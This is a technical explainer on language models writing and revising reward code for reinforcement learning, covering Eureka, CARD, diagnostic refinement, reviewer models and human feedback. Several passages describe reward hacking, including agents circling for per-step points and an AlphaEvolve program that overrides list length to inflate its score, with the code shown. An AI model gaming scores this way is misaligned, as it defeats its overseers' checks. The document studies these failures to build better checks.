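Ma and colleagues tested Eureka with the March 2023 version of GPT-4 on 29 tasks. Nine came with Isaac Gym, NVIDIA's simulator for graphics cards, and 20 involved a pair of robot hands. Eureka's rewards matched or beat expert-written ones on all nine Isaac tasks and on 15 of the 20 others, which is 83% of the total. To compare tasks with different units, Ma and colleagues used a normalised score on the Isaac tasks:

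(Eureka − sparse) / |human − sparse|

"Sparse" is the result of training directly on F, and "human" is the result of training with the expert's reward, so a score of 1 means matching the result from the expert's reward. Ma and colleagues capped each task's score at 3 so that a few very large gains would not dominate the average. With that cap, the average improvement over the experts was 52%.

The comparison is biased in both directions. Ma and colleagues kept PPO settings that the benchmarks' developers had tuned for the expert rewards, which favoured the experts. Eureka had the advantage of checking hundreds of functions against F, and nobody ran the same search for the experts. When Ma and colleagues started Eureka from expert functions on a selection of the two-handed tasks, the resulting rewards beat both the expert's reward and ordinary Eureka on every task. For pouring from a kettle,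 the success rate rose from 11% with the expert's reward to 91%.

In one of two ablations of the loop, GPT-4 received only the F scores, without the values of the separate reward parts. This lowered the average normalised score on the Isaac tasks by 28.6%, and the drop was larger for robots with many state variables. F can show that a running humanoid is slow, but not that the height part of its reward is too small to matter.

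In the other ablation, GPT-4 wrote 32 first drafts with no revision. Writing 16 drafts and then 16 revisions of the best one gave better rewards on both sets of tasks. Both versions produced 32 functions, so the gain came from revision rather than extra attempts. This is good evidence for feedback from training, at least for the GPT-4 of 2023. A newer model may write better first drafts, leaving less to improve.

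A poor training result doesn't always mean a poor reward, though. Ma and colleagues also used Eureka to make a simulated hand spin a pen. A policy trained on the spinning pattern from the start never completed a cycle. With the same reward, a policy first trained to turn the pen to random angles completed many cycles in a row. A model given only the summary of the failed run might well have rewritten a reward that worked.

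### Judging a revision from old rollouts

Training takes up most of the time in this loop, and CARD, the system by Sun and colleagues, is designed to avoid some of it. CARD's evaluator, which judges the reward code, is an ordinary script that makes no language model calls. After a training run, it returns a summary much like Eureka's, along with values sampled from the rollouts with the highest and lowest total reward, so the model can compare them in detail.

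The evaluator stores these rollouts and records which ones succeeded. When the model returns a revised reward function, the script calculates, without any training, the reward it would have assigned to each stored rollout. If failed rollouts would have received more reward than successful ones, the revision probably rewards the wrong thing. CARD then skips training and returns the comparison to the model.

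In its strict form, the test requires every success to score higher than every failure. Sun and colleagues relaxed this to an accuracy of 80%. They compare the average reward per step because an episode often ends once the task is done, so a failure that lasts 200 steps can collect more total reward than a success that takes 50.

The printed formula overcorrects for this. It discounts each reward by γᵗ and divides the sum by the number of steps. Suppose γ is 0.95, a success earns 1 point per step for 50 steps, and a failure earns 2 points per step for 200 steps. The formula gives 0.37 for the success and 0.20 for the failure, so the reward function passes the test. But training maximises the discounted total, which is about 18 for the success and 40 for the failure, so the agent would learn to avoid finishing. Without the discount, the test would catch this case.

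The test can save at most one training run in three when CARD makes its usual two revisions. CARD still has to train with the first draft to obtain rollouts and with the last revision to obtain a policy. The test would save more in a longer search. It also needs both successes and failures to compare, so it cannot be used if the first policy never succeeds, which is when help is most needed.

Sun and colleagues tested CARD with a GPT-4 version from late 2023 on 12 manipulation tasks. Its rewards roughly matched or beat expert-written ones on 10 tasks, and were clearly better on three of those. CARD matched or beat Eureka on every task while using far fewer tokens. On a door-unlocking task, the first revision made no difference. The second, which followed feedback about the order of the rollouts, added a large bonus for completing the task, and the success rate rose considerably.

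A third revision helped with two difficult tasks, unlocking a door and sweeping an object into a hole, but made results considerably worse for pressing a handle and turning a tap. Sun and colleagues suspect that the model makes unwanted changes once a reward is good. A script can guard against this by keeping the version with the highest success rate instead of the latest one.

### A reward for walking in circles

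Wang and colleagues treat a reward function that trains an agent badly as a program to debug. Their 2026 study mainly uses MiniGrid, a collection of grid-world games that includes DoorKey, the game with the key and the locked door. One reward function for DoorKey gave the agent 0.02 points for every step forward, so 50 steps earned 1 point, the most that MiniGrid gives for reaching the goal. The agent learned to walk in circles, and it collected a high reward but succeeded only about 5% of the time.

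Wang and colleagues call this reward flooding, where small rewards at every step add up until they outweigh the reward for finishing. Their audit found two other types of failure. Some reward code misused the game's data or action numbers, as with "drop" and "pick up". More rarely, the bonuses were too small to guide the agent.

To find such faults, a script trains a policy for 500 episodes, which Wang and colleagues call a probe. It then checks the results against fixed rules:

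| Warning | Condition |
|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Average reward above 0.5 and success below 20% |
| Shaping too weak | Average reward below 0.1 and success below 10% |
| Plateau | Success between 10% and 70%, with less than 5 points of improvement after more than 1,000 episodes |

The plateau warning can't appear after a probe of only 500 episodes. For the agent that walks in circles, the message to the model would contain the reward code, the 5% success rate, the average reward and the warning about reward hacking. Every message ends with the same list of common mistakes, which includes a ban on bonuses at every step, an explanation of the action numbers and a warning that a bonus of 0.1 may be too small.

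The model then revises the function. This repeats for up to three rounds, or until the probe reaches 95% success. A new policy then trains for 3,000 episodes. The main experiments used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. The table gives the average success rate over ten repetitions.

| Game | No added reward | First draft | After refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, 8 × 8 grid | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% |
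| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% |

The gains on the first two games are large, though the KeyCorridor results varied a lot between repetitions. On LavaGap and FourRooms, the first draft of the reward made results worse and refinement only partly corrected this, so the agent still did better with no added reward. Results on three harder games stayed below 8% with every reward.

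### What in the message helped

Wang and colleagues describe one DoorKey refinement. The first draft gave a reward of 0.01 per step for holding the key, and its probe reached 29% success. Haiku removed that reward and added a bonus for exploring further to the right, which raised success in the next probe to 67%. Larger bonuses for the key and the door raised it to 78%. The final function, which gives only one-time bonuses and penalises standing still, reached 99% after full training.

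None of these probes could have triggered a warning under the published rules, because success was always above 20% and the plateau rule was inactive. Haiku must therefore have worked from the code, the numbers and the fixed list of mistakes.

Wang and colleagues' controls point the same way. They removed parts of the message and also tried two alternatives to refinement.

| Method | DoorKey | KeyCorridor |
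|---|---|---|
| First draft, 4,500 episodes of training | 57.9% | 54.8% |
| Best of three drafts, chosen by probe | 92.3% | 60.1% |
| Refinement with numbers only | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| Refinement with numbers and the fixed list | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| Refinement with numbers, list and warnings | 97.6% | 86.7% |

The first row uses as many episodes as a full refinement, so longer training alone does not explain the gains. Numbers without explanation helped Haiku little, and on KeyCorridor the result was worse than its first draft. The fixed list closed most of the gap there. The warnings may have helped further, but the difference between the last two rows is too small, given the spread between repetitions, to be sure.

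A fixed list doesn't depend on training, so it can go into the first prompt. In a further experiment, Wang and colleagues gave the model equivalent advice and a complete description of the game before it wrote anything. They compared each first draft with its refined version:

| Model | DoorKey | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.2% → 94.6% | 52.1% → 46.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 91.1% → 99.9% | 84.2% → 99.9% |
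| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.5% → 99.6% | 62.7% → 77.9% |

Refinement lost much of its advantage because better instructions had already improved most of the first drafts. None of the six differences is statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons, but with ten repetitions each, the experiment could easily miss a useful effect. For Opus 5 on KeyCorridor, refinement improved four of the ten repetitions and left the other six unchanged, which is encouraging but not conclusive.

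A small search in Eureka's style did at least as well as diagnostic refinement with the same number of calls and episodes. Haiku wrote two drafts without warnings, then revised the better one once in each of two further calls. This search averaged 98.4% on DoorKey and 61.7% on KeyCorridor, compared with 94.6% and 46.5% for diagnostic refinement, though these differences could also be chance. Together, the controls suggest listing known mistakes in the first prompt and probing more than one draft before trying repeated diagnosis.

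Revising the reward is more worthwhile when the choice of reward function strongly affects success. Wang and colleagues trained five policies with each of five reward functions, using different random starts. The choice of function accounted for an estimated 96% of the variation in success on DoorKey, but only 7% on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The estimates are rough, but rewriting the reward probably won't help much when the same function gives very different results from run to run.

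### The cost of a round that includes training

The table compares the loops for one task, leaving out extra calls after crashes.

| Method | Calls for reward code | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Returning a traceback | 1 per round | None |
| Ma and colleagues, one search | 80 | Up to 80 runs |
| Sun and colleagues | 3 | 2 or 3 runs |
| Wang and colleagues | Up to 4 | Up to 3 short probes and 1 full run |

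Sun and colleagues count 96 calls for Eureka because they count the first batch separately from the five rounds of revision. Xie and colleagues needed between half an hour and ten hours to train one policy on ManiSkill2. At that rate, 80 runs in a row would take 40 to 800 hours, and CARD's two or three would take 1 to 30. Model fees are small by comparison. Wang and colleagues estimate that the 462 successful calls in their three-model comparison cost $9.49, or about 2 cents each.

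Shorter probes save time but can give misleading results. When Wang and colleagues cut the DoorKey probe from 500 episodes to 300, one of three repetitions ended with 0% success. On KeyCorridor, 800-episode probes led to 100% success in all three repetitions, compared with an average of 40% for 500-episode probes. Three repetitions are few, but running 300 more episodes per probe is worthwhile if it prevents 3,000 episodes of training on a bad reward.

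*Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Mo, 2026) describes CoUR, a system designed to reduce the number of rounds by treating each part of a reward separately. A language model writes several versions of each part, and CoUR measures how similar they are in text and in meaning. The uncertainty of a part is 1 minus the higher of the two similarity scores, and the model rewrites the parts with high uncertainty. CoUR then tunes the numbers in each part with Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier results to choose which values to try next.

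Leaving the numbers to an optimiser makes sense, because a language model has no good way to guess whether a weight should be 0.3 or 0.5. Mo reports that the optimiser converged 35% faster and used 25% less computation than a language model choosing the numbers. The uncertainty scores cut training iterations by another 20%. CoUR scored 5.62 on the Isaac tasks, compared with 2.66 for Eureka.

These savings are hard to check because Mo gives them without error bars and does not report how many training runs went into each finished reward. They therefore don't show that CoUR uses fewer resources than Eureka overall. The uncertainty score measures agreement, so it can't detect a mistake that all the versions share. Tuning each part of the reward separately may also miss interactions like the one in the humanoid reward, where the right weight for height depended on the size of the speed reward.

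### The success measure has to exist first

Every score in these loops depends on a definition of success that somebody wrote beforehand. Eureka ranks its candidates by F. CARD can drop F, but only because the simulator marks each rollout as a success or a failure. Wang and colleagues' rules use the success rate to distinguish a good reward from one that gives out many easy points.

Wang and colleagues applied their rules to Hopper and to HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. Neither task defines success, so the simulator recorded every episode as a failure, even though the total reward per episode could be around 2,000. High reward with 0% success triggers the reward-hacking warning, so the warning appeared in every round, and Haiku responded by removing useful parts of the reward. On Hopper, refinement ended with a score of 525, compared with 882 for the standard reward after the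 same 1,600 episodes of training.

Even a sound measure can raise a false alarm, because early in training an agent that is slowly learning to use the key can look the same as one that has settled for easy points. When Wang and colleagues switched off the reward-hacking warning on KeyCorridor, average success over three repetitions rose from 71% to 100%.

For the two running tasks, they replaced the success rules with a check on whether the total reward falls or stays flat during the probe. This ended the false alarms but brought no reliable improvement, and Hopper mainly seemed to need longer training. The new check also can't detect the failures that the success rules were meant to catch. For example, the DoorKey agent that walked in circles would probably have passed it, because its total reward would have risen as it learned to keep walking.

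## What a clean run cannot show about intent

Suppose a vase stands next to the cube in Lift Cube, and the arm has to lift the cube without touching the vase. Suppose also that `first_hit` is True only on the step when the arm first touches the vase.

```python
def reward(gripper, cube, grasped, height, first_hit):
    r = 1 - np.tanh(5 * np.linalg.norm(cube - gripper))
    if grasped:
        r += 1
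        r += 1 - np.tanh(5 * abs(0.2 - height))
    if first_hit:
        r -= 10
    return r
```

Changing `-=` to `+=` in the seventh line turns the penalty into a bonus, and training then favours an arm that hits the vase on its way to the cube. Both versions use the same variables, types and shapes, and return one number in every state. Any input that crashes one also crashes the other, so either both versions pass an execution check or both fail it.

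Running the check again doesn't help. By Bayes' rule,

odds of a reversed sign after a pass = odds before × P(pass if reversed) / P(pass if correct)

A reward function with its sign reversed is as likely to pass the check as the correct version. The ratio of the two probabilities is therefore 1, and a clean run doesn't change the odds that the sign is wrong. If 2% of such functions have the wrong sign before the check, then 2% of those that pass have it too, even if they pass a thousand times. Repeated runs can expose crashes in untested branches, but no state crashes the reversed version without also crashing the correct one.

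*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the automatic checkers that people use to train language models, gives a formula that leads to the same result. Let r* be the reward the designer intends and r̃ the reward the checker gives. *Checking the Checkers* writes the average of r̃ for a given r* as

ρ⁺ + (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻) r*

where ρ⁺ is the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts and ρ⁻ the share of right answers that it rejects. For the two vase rewards, let r* be 1 for the correct sign and 0 for the reversed one. The execution check accepts both, so ρ⁺ is 1 and ρ⁻ is 0. The factor in front of r* is then 0, and the checker's output does not depend on the sign at all.

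A script could also check the number that the function returns. With the gripper ten centimetres from the cube, the function returns −9.46 for the step that hits the vase if the sign is correct, and 10.54 if it is reversed. Both are valid numbers, so the script can flag one as wrong only if somebody has already programmed it to treat hitting the vase as bad.

### Other faults that run

Deleting the last `if` and the line below it leaves a function that still runs but ignores the vase. A term can also be present but have no effect. Li and colleagues give the example of a Minecraft reward with a penalty for "magma", when the game's name for the block is "lava". If the code looks up the distance to magma and defaults to a safe value when it finds none, the penalty never applies.

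Wrong units can remove a term in the same way. If the model writes the target height in centimetres, as 20, the fifth line calculates the tanh of about 100, which Python stores as exactly 1. The lifting term is then 0 at every height the arm can reach. The arm still collects about 2 points per step for gripping the cube, but nothing more for lifting it.

Measuring from the wrong starting point has a similar effect. For the task of lifting a cube 15 centimetres above the table, the model that Perez and colleagues used correctly added 0.15 to 0.82, the height in metres of the cube's centre when it rests on the table. If it had returned 0.15 alone, the target would have been 82 centimetres lower, below the table top, and Python would not have raised an error.

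Weights can be wrong even if every term has the right sign. In the vase reward, holding the cube at its target height earns 3 points per step, or about 60 points over a long rollout with γ at 0.95. Suppose reaching around the vase delays the lift by ten steps. The 60 points then fall to 60 × 0.95¹⁰, or about 36. That is a loss of about 24 points, while the penalty for hitting the vase is only 10. Even with the partial credit that the arm collects during the detour, training will probably favour hitting the vase.

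The instruction may also be unclear. One of Perez and colleagues' tasks was to put the cube "on the diagonal of the table", but a table has two diagonals. They marked the generated target as wrong. In a separate experiment, they specified the diagonal from the top right corner to the bottom left, and the generated target was right. One pair of tasks can't establish that the wording made the difference, but it shows how a function can match a reasonable reading of an instruction and still not do what the person wanted. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on rewards for coding agents, treats this as a general problem because people leave part of their intent unstated, so any check is only a proxy for what they want.

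### What a success measure misses

Judging the trained policy with a fitness function F catches the reversed sign if F counts collisions. If F is only the share of rollouts in which the arm lifts the cube, the wrong reward can score higher. The numbers below are invented, but the pattern is plausible because the straight route past the vase is shorter, so fewer rollouts run out of time.

| | Penalty of 10 | Bonus of 10 |
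|---|---|---|
| Arm lifts the cube | 90% | 94% |
| Arm hits the vase | 2% | 98% |
| Arm lifts the cube and leaves the vase alone | 89% | 2% |

A search that ranks rewards by the first row keeps the bonus, while one that ranks them by the last row keeps the penalty.

Selection can also make a rare fault common. Suppose a model writes 16 reward functions per batch, as in Ma and colleagues' system, and each has a 5% chance of a reversed sign. At least one is then reversed in 56% of batches (1 − 0.95¹⁶). If a reversed function always gets the highest F score in its batch, the search picks one in all of those batches, whereas a random choice would pick one only 5% of the time.

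F sometimes reveals a reversed sign by accident. If the bonus applied to every step of contact instead of only the first, the arm might press against the vase for the whole rollout and never lift the cube, which would leave its F score close to zero. A measure that does not include collisions can reveal the fault only if the collisions interfere with something it measures.

A success measure can have the same fault as the reward, as it did in Perez and colleagues' experiments. They trained policies on nine tasks with generated reward code that scored each policy by distance from a generated target position. Three of the nine targets did not match the task, including the one meant to be 20 centimetres above the centre of the table. The success rates count how often the cube reached the generated target, so an arm that brought the cube to the wrong place could still count as a success. Perez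 and colleagues plot the rates for all nine tasks on a scale from 94% to 100%.

A language model can write F too. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* presents a system that derives its performance measures from a description of the robot and the task. This saves a person some work and can be useful if the description is complete. But if the description omits the vase, the measure probably will too.

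### Scores that programs and policies exploit

The general name for a high score that defeats the purpose of the score is reward hacking. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey that mainly covers language models, define the gap between the intended reward and the one used in training as

Δ = r* − r̃

Reward hacking occurs when training improves the score on r̃ at the expense of r*. Wang, Tian and colleagues connect this to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. A simple score gives the same value to many behaviours. In the vase example, F gives 1 to a careful lift and 1 to a lift that breaks the vase, and training settles on whichever is easier to learn. Wang, Tian and colleagues argue that stronger training makes this worse because it searches more thoroughly for behaviours that score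 well on r̃ but poorly on r*. They present this as a hypothesis, but it fits the arithmetic of picking the best of 16.

An example from mathematics shows how unexpected the result can be. Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, studied 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 experiments with AlphaEvolve over three months. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, has language models rewrite a program again and again to raise its score. The user supplies the function that calculates the score, and AlphaEvolve cannot change it. In one experiment, a program got around this by creating a new type of list with a different meaning of length. The idea takes only three lines of Python:

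```python
class Points(list):
    def __len__(self):
        return 1000
```

The study does not give the scoring function, but suppose it first checks that no two points in the list are too close together, then uses `len` to count the items and adds 1 to the score for each. A `Points` list with three well-spaced items passes the check, because Python goes through the three real items, but it scores 1,000 because `len` returns 1,000. The program and the scoring function both run without an error.

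One participant said they often "thought it was doing well" when "it was cheating". The developers had added a critic, a language model with a list of known tricks, to inspect each experiment before it started. The critic found many common problems, but new ones still often appeared during the search. Bäuerle and colleagues did not count how many problems the critic found or missed, and they acknowledge that the evidence for tools like this is limited.

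With reward code, it is usually the trained policy that finds the loophole. The diamond search in Li and colleagues' Minecraft experiments went through three versions of the reward:

1. The first version rewarded movement, and the agent collected the reward by moving back and forth. GPT-4 changed the code to reward new locations.
2. The agent kept dying in lava, although the reward already penalised lost health. GPT-4 added a penalty for lava that stayed in view.
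3. The agent then looked up or down so that the lava was out of view, which also stopped it from exploring. GPT-4 restricted how far it could tilt its view, and the agent learned to turn left or right instead.

A careful reader might have predicted the first loophole from the code. The third is much harder to predict, because a penalty for having lava in view looks sensible, but an agent can learn to avoid it by looking at the ceiling. In each case, GPT-4 identified the problem from recordings of the agent's failures.

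Checking the score before training helps, but it won't catch every problem. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a reinforcement-learning run for groups of language-model agents. Its developers audited the training environments beforehand but still made 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories during the run. Some environments gave away the answers, for example by returning the names of hidden tests. Others contained broken tasks, so 305 is not a count of reward hacks.

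*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends fuzzing the checker before training, which means feeding it many unusual inputs to see what it wrongly accepts. A person could test F in the same way by writing a few false successes by hand, such as a rollout with a lifted cube and a broken vase, and another in which the arm flings the cube at the ceiling. If F accepts either, it needs another condition.

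### Asking another model to review the code

A language model can also read the reward code and compare it with the task. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested this on almost exactly the fault in the vase example in *Language Models as Efficient Reward Function Searchers for Custom-Environment Multi-Objective Reinforcement*. In their simulation, mobile agents collect data while avoiding collisions, staying inside a border and saving energy. GPT-4o writes a separate piece of reward code for each requirement. A script trains with each piece separately, and a model reads the training log and judges whether the agent met the requirement. If not, another call to the model, the reward critic, lists possible causes, rereads the simulator code and the requirement, and writes a corrected version.

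Xie, Xu and colleagues reversed the sign of the collision penalty by hand, changing `reward -= ...` to `reward += ...`. The critic found and corrected the error. For comparison, they used a prompt in the style of Ma and colleagues' system, which returns the whole reward function to the model with its training statistics. With that prompt, GPT-4o changed only the weights, even when told that the code contained errors.

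Changing the weights could not have worked. If the code adds w points for a collision, any positive w rewards collisions, and a smaller one only reduces the reward. The model would have to make w negative, which amounts to correcting the sign. A weight that is merely the wrong size is easier to correct. When Xie, Xu and colleagues made the energy penalty 500 times too large, their system needed 5.2 rounds on average to meet the requirements, with five sets of weights per round.

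The experiment shows that a model can find a reversed sign, but not how reliably. It covers one error on one task and gives no count of attempts. A critic that misses half of all such errors would still find a single one half the time. The comparison also changes several things at once. The critic had a single piece of code, a clear requirement of zero collisions and a report that the agent had not met it, while the other prompt had the whole function and a table of numbers. The critic's advantage may come mostly from being asked a narrower question.

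Li and colleagues measured the effect of a critic on trained agents. Their critic compares GPT-4's reward code with the comments GPT-4 wrote to explain its plan, and checks whether the code accounts for the rules of the game. It can return the code for changes up to three times. The table shows how often the agent found diamonds, with and without a separate model that analyses recordings of failures.

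| | Without the critic | With the critic |
|---|---|---|
| Without analysis of failures | 35.1% | 40.5% |
| With analysis of failures | 43.1% | 45.2% |

The agent had already learned from recorded play and succeeded 38.9% of the time before this training, so training with unreviewed reward code left it slightly worse. The critic added 5.4 percentage points on its own but only 2.1 when the system also analysed failures, probably because the two steps catch some of the same problems. Li and colleagues attribute the 2.1 points to correcting errors like "magma", but the critic also corrects syntax, and they don't report how many errors of each kind it found. They also don't report how much results varied between training runs, so a difference as small as 2.1 points could be due to chance.

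A critic that compares code with comments can only find a mismatch between the two. If GPT-4's plan does not mention lava and its code has no lava penalty, the code matches the plan, so the critic finds no mismatch. Once the reward code runs, *RF-Agent* (2026) has a model summarise it again so that the description of the design fits the code. This keeps the system's records accurate for later revisions. But an accurate summary of the reversed vase reward would describe a bonus for hitting the vase, which would expose the error only if somebody compared the summary with the original request.

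Newer research on ordinary software gives a less encouraging picture of model reviewers. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) examined programming tasks whose tests accept wrong solutions. A language model wrote additional tests to reject the wrong solutions, and another model judged whether each new test would do so. The audit then ran the tests to find out:

- 61.9% of the new tests rejected the correct solution.
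- Of 61 tests that the judge had approved and that a run could settle, the judge was wrong about 30.
- The judge reported that seven faulty tasks were now repaired, but only one was.

The judge did somewhat better on tests that had first accepted the correct solution, with 16 wrong verdicts out of 42. Running the tests was much more reliable than asking a model about them. But reward code usually has no correct solution to run the tests on.

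Training a reviewer specifically for this job may help. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained critics whose advice raised pass rates on programming problems by up to 106% relative to the baseline, but those problems came with tests that defined a correct answer. *SemOPT* (2026), which is closer to the problem here, trains a reviewer for programs that solve optimisation problems. It uses pairs of programs in which only one is faithful to the problem, and some of the wrong programs are altered on purpose. Every program in the training data runs and returns a value, so the reviewer has to learn the faults that an execution check misses.

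The same method would suit reward code. A developer could take a reward function that is known to work, reverse a sign in one copy, delete a term in another and change the units in a third, then count how many of these faults a reviewer finds. The number of planted faults needs to be fairly large, because a reviewer that finds all 20 of 20 could still miss up to about 14% of similar faults, at the 95% confidence level.

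### Tests written from the generated code

A script can ask the model for a test instead of an opinion. Perez and colleagues did this after the correction loop. The prompt printed in their main text gives the model a request for a functional test, some guidelines and the generated function. Of the 32 target-position functions, 28 (87.5%) passed validation, but a separate list marks the targets for 30 of the tasks as correct. If both figures describe the same functions, validation rejected at least two correct ones.

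The larger problem is that the test comes from the code it is supposed to check. A model given only the vase reward with `r += 10` has to infer the function's purpose from its code. It may well write a test that expects a high reward for hitting the vase, and the faulty code would pass that test. A model may guess from the name `first_hit` that a collision is bad, but a name such as `contact` would not suggest this. Another version of the prompt, in the appendix, includes the task, which helps, but the model still sees the generated code and can copy its assumptions.

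Perez and colleagues print one generated test, for moving a cube to the top right corner of the table. The guidelines asked the model to check only whether rewards are positive or negative, but the test expects exact values. It has several mistakes:

- It expects a reward of 0 with the cube at the target and 0.15 with the cube ten centimetres above it, so missing the target earns more than reaching it.
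- It describes three cubes as being at the target, but one of them is about 21 centimetres away. It still expects a success.
- It places the target 15 centimetres above the floor, although the table is 78 centimetres high.

A correct reward function would fail this test, so a correction loop that relied on it would prompt the model to change correct code. The test dates from 2023, and current models should make fewer such mistakes, but even a better model can't recover an intention that is missing from its prompt.

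For many faults, a test can be much simpler if its author works from the task instead of the code. This one calls the vase reward twice in the same state:

```python
safe = reward(gripper, cube, True, 0.1, first_hit=False)
hit = reward(gripper, cube, True, 0.1, first_hit=True)
assert hit < safe
```

The test passes if the sign is correct, because `hit` is then 10 points lower. If the sign is reversed, the last line raises an AssertionError, and the ordinary correction loop can handle the error from the traceback. The test also fails if the reward ignores `first_hit`, because the two values are then equal. A second test could raise a gripped cube from 10 to 20 centimetres and require a higher reward, which would expose the target height of 20 metres.

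Checking the reward weights requires comparing two whole rollouts. In one, the arm could hit the vase and lift the cube early; in the other, it could avoid the vase and lift the cube ten steps later. The careful rollout should have the higher discounted total reward, but with a penalty of 10 for hitting the vase, it probably does not. This comparison takes far less computation than training a policy, but somebody has to decide how long a delay is acceptable to save the vase. Likewise, someone writing a test for putting the cube on the diagonal of the table has to choose a diagonal, and the code can't show which one the person who gave the instruction meant.

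## How testing by people differs

The main difference between testing by people and the correction loop is that the loop tests only whether the code runs, while a person can also test it against intentions that nobody has written down. For example, a person who asks for a cube "on the diagonal" knows which diagonal they mean, even if neither the prompt nor the code specifies it.

People can check reward code by reading it, writing tests for it, or watching rollouts of the trained policy. The times in the table are rough estimates, except the training time, which comes from Xie and colleagues' ManiSkill2 experiments.

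| | Correction loop | Reading code | Writing tests | Watching rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected result | No error | The reader's idea of the task | The author's idea of the task, in writing | The viewer's idea of the task, including things they realise only on seeing them |
| Cases | The script's test inputs | Any the reader thinks of | Any the author writes down | Whatever happens in the chosen rollouts |
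| Faults found | Crashes | Wrong signs, missing terms, wrong units | Any that break a test | Unwanted behaviour, but often not its cause |
| Time | Seconds | Minutes | Minutes to write, seconds to run | Minutes, after half an hour to ten hours of training |

In the vase example, a careful reader could spot the reversed sign before training but might miss that the penalty is too small. A viewer would notice a problem as soon as the arm hit the vase, but that would be after hours of training.

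Viewers can miss rare faults. If the arm hits the vase in 5% of rollouts, ten random videos have a 60% chance of showing no collision, and it takes 59 videos to bring that chance below 5%. A script can check thousands of rollouts for collisions, but only once somebody has decided that collisions matter. Viewers can improve their odds of seeing a collision by choosing which cases to watch, such as rollouts that start with the vase right beside the cube.

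### An instruction with two meanings

In Xie and colleagues' system, a person watches videos of the policy after each training run, then writes a short description of what the robot does and a short request for an improvement. GPT-4 uses both texts to revise the reward code, and training starts again. The person sees the videos and a graph of training progress, but not the code.

One task used the Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. The instruction was "Control the Ant to lie down", which leaves open whether it should lie on its belly or its back. A reward that depends only on torso height, for example, gives both the same score. After watching the first policy, the viewer wrote that "the Ant's torso should be top down, not bottom up". GPT-4 rewrote the reward, and with the next policy the Ant lay the way the viewer wanted.

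Lying either way up satisfied the instruction, so neither an execution check nor a model comparing the code with the instruction could have found this problem. The viewer added a requirement that was in neither the prompt nor the code.

The comment is ambiguous too. Both halves literally describe an Ant on its back, since a torso with its top down has its bottom up. GPT-4 evidently interpreted the comment as the viewer intended. If it hadn't, the next video would have shown the mistake, so it makes sense for the viewer to check the result of every comment.

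People also judged success on all six walking, flipping and posing tasks, which had no expert-written reward. Xie and colleagues watched 100 rollouts per task and agreed on which ones succeeded. For "lie down", they counted 98 successes with reward code that GPT-4 wrote without feedback. They don't say whether the Ant's orientation affected the count, so a policy could score 98% and still not satisfy the viewer.

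### A robot that did not let go

The problem in Stack Cube was different. The robot has to place cube A on cube B and let go, and the instruction stated that the gripper must not be holding cube A at the end. GPT-4's first draft included this condition. Here is a shortened version:

```python
def reward(gripper, cube, top_of_b, grasped, still):
    gap = np.linalg.norm(top_of_b - cube)
    if gap <= 0.025 and still and not grasped:
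        return 5
    r = 1 - np.tanh(5 * np.linalg.norm(cube - gripper))
    if grasped:
        r += 1
        r += 1 - np.tanh(5 * gap)
    return r
```

The trained robot stacked the cube but kept hold of it. The code shows that the goal was right. Holding the cube in place earns about 3 points per step, while releasing it successfully earns 5.

The guidance towards that goal was poor. The function gives no partial credit for starting to open the gripper, and if the cube slips off, the score falls to 1 or less. Suppose a release works with probability p and a failed one leaves the robot with 1 point per step for the rest of the rollout. Letting go then pays only if

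5p + 1(1 − p) > 3

which means that p must be above one half. A robot that is still clumsy early in training does better by holding on. This calculation assumes that the rollout continues after success. If it ended there, a single payment of 5 points would be worth less than 3 points at every step, and the goal itself would be wrong.

The viewer commented that the robot should release cube A after stacking it. The instruction and the code already contained this requirement, so the comment only identified it as the one the policy had failed to meet. A script could have done the same by checking the three parts of the success condition in the simulator and finding that the cube was in place and at rest but still in the gripper. Stack Cube is therefore a weaker case for human testing than "lie down".

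GPT-4's revision raised the reward for letting go, but it also introduced a new problem. These are the approximate scores per step from the printed code:

| Position of cube A | First draft | After the first comment |
|---|---|---|
| In the gripper, 3 centimetres from its place | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| In the gripper, in place but still moving | 3 | 0 |
| In the gripper, in place and at rest | 3 | 5 |
| Released, in place and at rest | 5 | 10 |

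The score now drops to 0 as the cube arrives and jumps to 5 once the cube stops moving. The drop comes from a line meant to add 3 points for letting go and subtract 3 for holding on. GPT-4 put that line inside a block that runs only while the gripper holds the cube, so the bonus can never apply. The second revision contains the same kind of mistake.

After the first revision, the viewer reported that the robot sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. The drop in the score may be part of the reason. Someone could find that drop by reading the code, but not from the videos alone.

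Xie and colleagues gave two rounds of feedback on each of six drafts of reward code. Three drafts came from prompts that included an example of such code, and their success rate rose from zero to almost 100%. The other three came from prompts without an example and improved less, which Xie and colleagues attribute to the poorer first drafts.

These results are limited because Xie and colleagues used only three drafts per method and gave the feedback themselves. They suggest that people without technical knowledge could do this job, but their second comment asked for a "denser reward", a term few such people would know. They also didn't test revisions without human comments, so some of the gain may come from giving GPT-4 two more attempts. Two rounds of feedback require three training runs, which take between 1.5 and 30 hours in total at the reported speeds.

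### A slower run that viewers preferred

Ma and colleagues used human comments to change how a simulated humanoid runs. The fitness function for this task measures only forward speed, so a steady run and a reckless one at the same speed get the same score.

In a modified version of Eureka, GPT-4 wrote one reward function per round instead of 16, and a person's comments replaced the automatic summary of training. The comments were in everyday language so that people without technical knowledge could give them.

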